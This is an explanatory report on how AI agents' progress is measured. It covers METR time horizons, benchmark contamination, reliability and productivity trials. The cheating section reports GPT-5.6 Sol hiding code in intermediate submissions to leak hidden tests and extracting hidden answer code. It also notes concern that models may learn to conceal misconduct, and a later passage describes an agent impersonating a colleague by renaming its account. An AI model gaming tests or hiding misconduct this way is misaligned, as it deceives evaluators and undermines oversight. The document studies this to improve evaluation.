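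Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the relationship between time and difficulty in October 2026. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible function f, which they estimated from the results of all 26 AI systems together:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

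Here p is the chance of success on a task of human length t, α is the ability of the AI system, and β is a constant shared by all systems. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to a version of METR's curve in which every system has the same slope.

The best-fitting f was close to a straight line except for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check the result, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their formulas to most of the task families and predicted success on the rest. Both formulas did better than the shared-slope version of METR's formula on all 12 measures of accuracy.

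Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, while estimates for the latest models barely changed. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

They also found that METR's horizons closely match the abilities in their own formula once both are on the same scale. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. That supports the claim that progress is steady, but not the more intuitive claim that each doubling of the horizon means the same amount of improvement.

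The pattern may not hold for longer tasks, such as those Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty might level off or rise steeply for tasks longer than 30 hours, and that a straight-line formula would not detect either change.

SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs worth more than $1 million in total. OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed at it. Kwa thinks price should be a decent proxy for the hours a job takes, and doesn't know why it didn't predict success. Prices may reflect urgency or haggling as much as hours, or human time may be a poor guide to how hard these jobs are for AI.

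Other results suggest that human completion time may predict agents' success unusually well on METR's tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found only a weak relationship between human time and success on questions about videos, and Matthias Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of economically useful tasks. Where the relationship is weak, a time horizon can still be calculated, but it is little help in predicting which tasks an agent will fail.

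### Disputes over the curve

METR corrected an error in its calculation on 3 March 2026. Its program was supposed to choose the curve that made the observed successes and failures most probable, but it also penalized steep curves, so every curve came out slightly too shallow. According to Barry's note, the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. METR's chart had therefore slightly overstated the recent acceleration.

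The corrected curve still predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures makes the curve shallower, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

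Barry then tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For Opus 4.6, the estimated time horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Most of the changes lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% one, but estimates from reasonable choices generally stayed within METR's wide confidence intervals. Barry thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve.

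In Barry's tests, the curve that best predicted results on unseen tasks used one slope for every model. With a shared slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so both must double at the same rate. METR's published curves have separate slopes, but Kwa warns that their 80% horizons are still not fully independent of the 50% ones. The similar trends in the 50% and 80% horizons are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that agents' reliability is improving as fast as their 50% horizons.

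Forecasts also depend on the shape chosen for the trend across models. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the version 1.1 data. All four fit the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The measurements can support a claim of rapid growth so far, but they don't show whether growth will stay exponential, speed up or slow down.

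Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that a higher benchmark score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but may not show how many times better. A small rise in score could mean a large gain in useful ability, or hardly any. METR's human times make the scale easier to understand, but neither they nor better fitting can remove this problem.

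### Measurements that could settle the dispute

METR or an independent group could test Witkin's central claim by choosing tasks of every length at random, paying specialists a fixed fee to complete them, and comparing their times with the recorded ones. If the specialists were three times as fast at every length, the growth rate would not change. If they were twice as fast on one-hour tasks and five times as fast on ten-hour ones, the recent doubling time would be closer to six months. If five specialists attempted each of 20 ten-hour tasks, the work would take about 1,000 hours at the recorded pace, or about 40% of the 2,529 hours of human work behind the 2025 study.

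One reader of Witkin's article suggested something similar, that Witkin write down predictions and take them to METR or another group for a replication. METR could also release enough information about who timed which tasks for others to test for the bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for. It could replace its guesses for the longest tasks with measured times. Timing engineers on a sample of SWE-Lancer jobs would help to show whether a job's price is a poor guide to how long it takes, or whether the time it takes is a poor guide to whether agents can do it.

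## Contamination, training to the test and cheating

A time horizon depends on which tasks an agent passes and fails as well as on how long those tasks take people, and a pass can overstate the agent's skill. The model may have seen the answer during training, which researchers call contamination. Its developer may have trained it so heavily for one kind of test that its score is a poor guide to how well it does other work. The agent may also have cheated.

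| Why the score is too high | How researchers can detect it |
|---|---|
| Contamination | Ask the model for details it could only remember, disguise familiar tasks, or use tasks newer than the model |
| Training to the test | Test the same skill in another form, and test work that developers don't train for |
| Cheating | Read the agent's actions and reasoning, then close the loophole and run the task again |

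### What models remember of SWE-bench

Most of the evidence on contamination concerns SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 problems come from 12 public Python projects. The agent receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its changes. The real fixes are public, so they can end up in a model's training data.

OpenAI published the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many tests reject correct work and that models have seen some of the answers. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests require a function called get_annotation, a name the problem description never mentions, so a working repair that uses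 any other name fails.

These flaws lower scores, but they also help expose contamination, because a model that passes may have remembered the missing detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the Django project, required a setting called edit_only, which the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included a remark that Django might have added edit_only around version 4.1.

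OpenAI then had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5.2 about every problem. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

Scores have since risen higher than the flaws should allow. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 97% in September 2026, so it failed 15 problems and passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. Memorization is a likely reason, although a stronger model may also be better at guessing what a hidden test requires.

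### How much memory adds to the score

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested ten models' memory by asking them to name the faulty file from the problem description and project name, without seeing the code. The best model was right 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but no model did better than 53% on problems from other popular projects. A gap remained when the researchers left out descriptions that mentioned file locations.

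In another test, models received only the code just before a repair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced at least one repaired passage exactly in 12% of problems, the lowest share, and Claude 4 Opus did so in 32%, the highest. If newer models have memorized more, contamination makes progress look faster than it is.

A model that remembers part of a repair might have succeeded without that memory. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring the effect of memory by disguising the projects. They renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote passages near the fault, without changing how the software behaved. A component called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite.

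| Model | Original problems solved | Disguised problems solved | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini's drop is probably larger than is typical, because that model attempted only the 300 problems with the strongest signs of contamination. For the other three models, new names reduced performance more than any other single change. In one Django problem, an agent submitted the same repair but needed 217 actions instead of 37. Familiarity had saved it a long search, as it would an engineer who knew the project.

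To check whether the disguise had made the problems harder, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 problems that were newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.3%) with the disguise and the same number without it. That supports contamination as the explanation, but 19 solved problems are too few to rule out a modest effect of the disguise.

### Results on newer problems

A benchmark can also avoid contamination by collecting new problems continually. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated system that does this and tests every model in the same simple scaffold. On the SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 65.3% of 57 problems from February 2026. The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the time was about 81%. Contamination could explain some of that gap, but the SWE-rebench problems may also be harder.

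Comparing two models on the same new problems is a better way to measure progress. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.3% of the February problems, 5.3 points more than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was about four months older. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen by 6 points in the six months before OpenAI dropped the benchmark. The newer results suggest that models were still improving at about the rate SWE-bench Verified showed, although OpenAI had concluded that gains on it no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software work. The comparison is rough because it uses only 57 problems.

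OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, partly because none of the models it questioned could recall a complete repair from it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported that the best score on the public part of that benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But it also estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others were lenient enough to pass incomplete repairs. A benchmark with both faults can understate one model's ability and overstate another's, even if neither has seen the answers.

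METR's tasks are less exposed than SWE-bench because METR keeps most of them private, but Witkin reports in Transformer that about 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, which METR acknowledges. Witkin also identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the 2025 study. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Models could have seen these tasks, but the figures don't measure how many they remembered. METR could estimate how much this exposure affects the trend by recalculating it without those 21 families.

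### Training for the tasks on METR's chart

*How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could raise its model's time horizon without using any of METR's answers. During 2025, the best models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours. Only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range, so one more success raises the pass rate there by about 7 percentage points. Most HCAST tasks of about this length were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, and their published descriptions would help a developer buy or generate similar exercises.

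In the post's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training for them because the skill is dangerous. If so, a decision about one subject shortened the model's estimated horizon for software work as a whole. The post does not claim that developers are targeting METR's chart, since they have commercial reasons to train for the same subjects.

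Version 1.1 of METR's collection has 60 more HCAST tasks, so a few tasks are less likely to determine the result, and it still shows fast growth. But a larger collection doesn't solve the problem of subject matter. In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa argued that developers can train on anything a program can grade, so METR's tests will overestimate real-world performance unless the tasks are more realistic than the developers' own exercises, which is hard to achieve.

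A skill is real even if a developer trained it on purpose. Someone who practises parking for a driving test learns to park, and an agent that practises repairing software may become good at it. METR's June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 is evidence of a real gain of this kind. The model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before (METR, 2026).

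This defence fails if the learner has memorised where the cones are at the test centre. An agent might likewise learn what automatic graders usually check, and do worse when the same work comes in another form. The defence also fails when people use the score to judge work that the training left out. A sample of tasks represents a whole field only if the developer prepared the model about equally well for the rest of that field. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and in a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. Practice on clearly specified, automatically graded tasks could easily leave these weaknesses in place.

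### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

METR defines cheating as including reward hacking and any method the task forbids. An agent can also pass without cheating even when its work is wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) found that one in five SWE-bench repairs counted as solved were wrong but passed because the tests were weak.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which it detected cheating.

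| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Exclude them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. That is 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR has few tasks long enough to measure horizons in this range, and excluding the cheating runs left it with no data on several of them. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

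No rule for scoring runs in which an agent cheats is clearly right. Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times, passing honestly four times, failing honestly twice and cheating four times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator excludes those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The right figure depends on what the agent would have done without the loophole. If it cheated only when it was stuck, 40% is right, but if it cheated because that was quicker, it might have passed some or all of those four runs honestly.

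The score can therefore be too low as well as too high. Finding and using a loophole may also take skill, especially in cybersecurity, even though it doesn't show that the agent can do the assigned task. An employer would rightly count the run as a failure, but someone assessing whether the agent could escape its controls would want to know how it found and used the loophole.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that, under METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from four months earlier. METR judged the model's ability from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models in software and research.

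Evaluators could get a better measurement by closing the loopholes and repeating the runs. They could also make the rules clearer, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. But they can correct only for the cheating they find. METR had access to the model's unedited reasoning, which makes cheating easier to spot. It warned that future models might show less misconduct because they had learned to hide it.

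### How much of the gain these effects could explain

On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 4.4% to 79.2% by December 2025, according to *SLR-Eval* (2026). Disguising the projects lowered scores by 6 to 14 points, or 8% to 19% of that rise. Contamination could account for a larger share, because Chen and colleagues did not test the strongest models and disguising a project may not prevent a model from using everything it memorized. But agents solve about 65% of new problems, so contamination is unlikely to explain most of the rise. It could explain much more of the later rise from 79% to 97%, which required passing many flawed problems.

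A rough calculation suggests that contamination has a limited effect on METR's chart too. Suppose a third of METR's tasks have public solutions, and remembering them raises the newest model's success rate on those tasks by 6 to 14 points but doesn't help older models at all. The newest model's overall pass rate would then be 2 to 5 points too high. If each doubling of task length contains about 6% of the tasks, its horizon would be too long by less than one doubling. The horizon doubled seven and a half times between GPT-4, at about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours.

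Contamination of this size could still account for part of the recent acceleration. If it all arose between o3 and Opus 4.6, the doubling time over that period would be about five months without it, instead of 3.7. The effect would be larger if public solutions help more with METR's tasks than familiar code helps with SWE-bench.

Cheating that METR detects can't have inflated its published horizons, because METR counts those runs as failures. Undetected cheating could have inflated them, but nobody has measured by how much. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol cast more doubt on measurements from mid-2026 onwards than on the growth before then.

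Targeted training may well explain more of the gain than contamination or cheating, but much of what it adds is real software skill. Whether that skill carries over to other work is less certain. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

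## Whether passing a test means usable and reliable work

An agent can pass a test without cheating and still produce work that nobody would use without changes. Automatic tests check whether software behaves correctly in particular cases, but the people who run a project also care whether the code is readable, documented and easy to maintain. An agent that passes a task once may also fail it on the next try, which matters more when it works unsupervised.

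### Work that passes the tests but needs repair

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with holistic scoring, in which a person judges whether the whole piece of work is good enough to use. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large public software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the hidden tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points, which is roughly what one would expect from its one-hour time horizon. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's attempts by hand and found none that a project could have accepted unchanged.

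Only four of those 15 attempts passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole task. These are rough judgements by reviewers who did not work on the projects, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

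In a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

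The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this correction, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' test-passing patches. The corrected approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores.

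The comparison with people is slightly unfair to the agents. Human developers usually revise a patch after reviewers comment on it, whereas each agent had one attempt. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which would normally count against a patch.

Maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, for breaking other parts of the software, and for failing to fix the problem. Claude 4 Opus passed maintainer review only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due only to code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, while GPT-5 wrote much lower-quality code than the Claude models.

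Automatic tests can also be too strict because developers often write them to check one particular fix, as OpenAI points out. But this strictness explains little of the gap here. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, for 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem.

METR found no sign that the gap between test scores and maintainers' approval rates was closing. Approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence for this difference is weak. The difference shrank to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1) when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, and it reversed in one of the three projects. A gap measured in points can also widen without the work getting worse. If maintainers approved half of the passing patches, a rise in test scores from 40% to 70% would raise approvals from 20% to 35%,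 and the gap would grow from 20 points to 35. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the results don't show whether later models have narrowed the gap.

METR thinks better prompts and a chance to respond to feedback would probably solve many of the problems, so it does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do. But people would be providing that help, and an agent that writes acceptable code only after someone has spelled out the project's standards is less autonomous than one that finds and follows them itself. METR noted in 2025 that developers could also train models to meet such standards if language models could reliably judge whether code meets them.

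### Messy tasks

Ordinary work differs from a benchmark in many ways besides its unwritten standards. Kwa and colleagues checked their longer tasks for some of these differences, using 16 signs of messiness such as an unfamiliar situation. In the failed runs they read, agents struggled particularly when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information that nobody had pointed them to.

Agents succeeded less often on the messier tasks, but their success rate rose about as fast as on the tidier ones. On an optimistic reading, agents will eventually reach any given success rate on messy work, but later than on tidy work.

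Sceptics can reply that the comparison covers only the milder kinds of mess, since a program scored every task and none involved other people. Kwa and colleagues accept part of this, saying they could not rule out much slower progress on the tasks in a software engineer's job. Data from inside AI companies also give the sceptics some support. Naam estimates that, at 80% success, time horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon.

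### Ord's half-life model

Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and the shape of that fall determines how reliable an agent is on short tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work, where a minute means a minute of human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material, and its 50% time horizon h is its half-life:

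P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 16-hour horizon passes half of all 16-hour tasks and a quarter of 32-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon at another success rate p is then:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

For 80% success, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, so the horizon is about 5 hours. For 99% success, log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145, so the horizon is about 14 minutes.

The hazard is the chance of failing at the next moment after succeeding so far. We would expect it to be constant if a task were a chain of small steps and the agent had to get every step right. A constant hazard fit METR's data well, which Ord took as indirect evidence that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks of 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would imply about 6% at 12 hours. Their actual success rate at 12 hours was more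 than 20%. Ord noted that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

Published 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's formula implies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but METR measured 15. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, where the formula predicts 44 minutes at 80%.

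Hamilton (2026) tried a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on:

P(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's model. When k is below 1, the hazard falls over time, so an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, compared with 0.37 for people. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but their values of k were no closer to the human value.

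In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this result and dropped the constant-hazard hypothesis. The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon and a large one at high success rates, as these calculated figures for an agent with a 16-hour horizon show:

| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR's curve with b = 1 | Weibull curve with k = 0.6 |
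|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 4 hours | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes | 50 seconds |

The data are not enough to determine which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for seven others. If horizons double every four months, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about two years after reaching 50% under a constant hazard, but nearly three and a half years after under the Weibull curve.

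### What a horizon curve can't reveal

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a falling hazard doesn't support the conclusion that agents recover well from mistakes. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall.

Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The agent passes 73% of one-hour tasks. If the hazard were the same constant for every task, the agent would pass 53% (0.73 squared) of two-hour tasks, but it passes 58%. Its hazard therefore seems to fall over time, although it is constant within each task. Zhao proves that any METR curve with a slope of 1 or less could arise in this way, and that a hazard that rises during each task could produce the same curve.

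Running each task several times helps to separate these cases, but only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested whether they are by giving a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. The model got all 24 steps of a chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but in only 573 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step chain. A second model showed a larger drop. Much of the effect came from the longer list of numbers in the prompt.

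Long tasks can therefore be harder from the start, and multiplying success rates for the separate parts may overstate an agent's chance of finishing the whole. Zhao's models had no tools and the task was artificial, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for leading agents. But analyzing which tasks an agent finished cannot rule the effect out, and METR's chart relies on that kind of data.

### Why METR does not report 99% horizons

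Choosing between the curves would require many more tasks on which agents almost always succeed. In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Version 1.1 of METR's collection has 228 tasks across all lengths. Even 300 tasks would leave little margin for error, because an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass 300 independent tasks in a row about 5% of the time.

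The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% were impossible to pass because of a broken grader, no agent could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero. If the tasks were too similar, they might miss the rare situations that make an agent fail in real use. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%, but nobody has enough data to check.

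### Consistency on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency directly with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Models answered each question in a single reply without tools. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The Google researchers ran 18 models six times on each question and estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

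The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistent.

| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

Consistency is improving quickly between versions, from a low starting point. The questions make models look worse than a random sample of easy questions would, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of their trial models had got wrong. Four people who attempted the original question in each group without tools were 91% accurate. Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, so the results are a poor guide to how often a coding agent makes mistakes.

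GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on the exam were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. If it had failed at random on 2.2% of tries, it would have gotten 16 in a row right only 70% of the time, but it did so 92.4% of the time.

### How much reliability unsupervised work needs

The success rate an agent needs depends on what a failure costs. If a success saves an amount s and an unnoticed failure costs an amount c, handing over the task pays off only when the success rate p satisfies

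p > c/(c + s)

An agent breaks even at a 50% success rate if a failure does as much harm as a success does good, but it needs 98% if a failure does 49 times as much harm. Kwa thinks tasks need a success rate of at least 98% when reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot.

An agent can be less reliable and still be useful if someone checks its work, because failures do less harm when they are caught. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours and checking the result takes one. If the agent succeeds half the time, the person spends one hour checking and an average of five hours redoing failures, which saves four hours per task. An agent can therefore be useful on tasks at its 50% time horizon, even though it would be useless on them if nobody checked its work.

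If a program can check the work, the agent can try again when it fails. If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds half the time would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries. But real attempts are far from independent. Zhao reports Nguyen and Fithian's finding that METR's agents either passed every run of a task or failed every run in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its time horizon and always failed another third. If it passed the rest half the time, four tries would raise its success rate from 50% to only about 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra gained even less from retrying on Humanity's First Exam, where four tries raised its score from 97.8% to 97.9%.

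Agents could also check their own work, but they often don't act on what they find. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The study covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents catch their mistakes and go on to succeed.

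Retrying also requires a way to undo the failed attempt. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that needed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back. Returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the mistake came from a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

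## What randomized trials of coding assistance show

The time an imperfect agent saves depends on how people work with it, which benchmarks can't measure because the agent works alone. METR pointed out in January 2026 that converting a time horizon into a speedup requires knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and coding by hand. A randomized trial measures the overall effect instead. Researchers randomly choose which developers may use AI, or on which tasks, and compare the two groups. If developers chose for themselves, they might use AI mainly on easy tasks, which would make it look faster than it is.

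Counts of lines of code or completed changes can rise without developers getting more done, because developers with AI may write longer code that does the same thing or split the same work into more pieces. METR avoided this problem in its 2025 trial by having developers define each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

### METR's 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already knew well. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

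Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent. The developers completed 246 tasks that took two hours on average, and other developers on the project usually reviewed the results.

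Chance gave the AI group slightly harder tasks, so Becker and colleagues used the forecasts to adjust for difficulty:

log T = α + βA + δ log F + ε

T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast for doing it without AI, and A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not. Fitting the formula to the data gives α, β and δ, and ε is the variation left over. Allowing AI multiplies the time by e^β. Tasks took 34% longer when AI was allowed, or 19% longer after adjusting for the forecast, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% for the adjusted figure.

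The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Experts' forecasts were no more accurate, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The trial is stronger evidence that people misjudged AI's effect than of the exact size of the slowdown. With only 16 developers, the interval for the slowdown comes close to zero. It widens somewhat when the calculation accounts for the fact that the trial could have sampled different developers, but a 20% saving is far outside it.

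The 349 technical workers METR surveyed in early 2026 reported a median threefold increase in speed from using AI. They also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the trial's developers were taking longer with AI than without it (METR, 2026). Both results could be right, because the two groups differed and value is not the same as speed. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

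### Why AI slowed the developers down

The developers could choose not to use AI, so it should not have slowed them down if they had judged its usefulness correctly. Becker and colleagues think the developers used it too much because they were overoptimistic. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including overoptimism.

Two other factors concern what the developers knew. They lost more time on kinds of task they had done before, and they often relied on unwritten knowledge of the project that the AI had no access to. For example, one developer explained that a line of code had to stay because of an old compatibility problem. The size of the projects also made AI less useful, and its output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code.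 In the screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it.

These explanations are tentative because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably. If they are right, AI might have helped newcomers to a project or people starting a small one from scratch.

Inexperience with the tools may not explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they were slowed down about as much as the others, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. The only developer then known to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI, which suggested that skill might take longer to develop. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. That developer had been slower with AI, and including their tasks reduced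 the estimated speedup for experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero.

Developers may also have been slower with AI because they did more ambitious work. They wrote 47% more code for each hour a task was forecast to take, though the difference was not statistically significant. But those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, when this explanation would have them slowed down more.

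Errors in the recorded times don't explain the slowdown either. Developers reported their own times, but screen recordings of the same tasks gave a similar slowdown, 25% compared with 24% from self-reports. Dropped tasks seem to have had little effect, since developers who completed all their assigned tasks were 21% slower with AI.

The choice of tasks is harder to dismiss. METR asked developers to split up tasks longer than two hours, and some said the tasks were smaller than their usual work. An agent that can work alone for hours might save more time on larger tasks, because the developer could do other work while it ran.

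### Developers who would not work without AI

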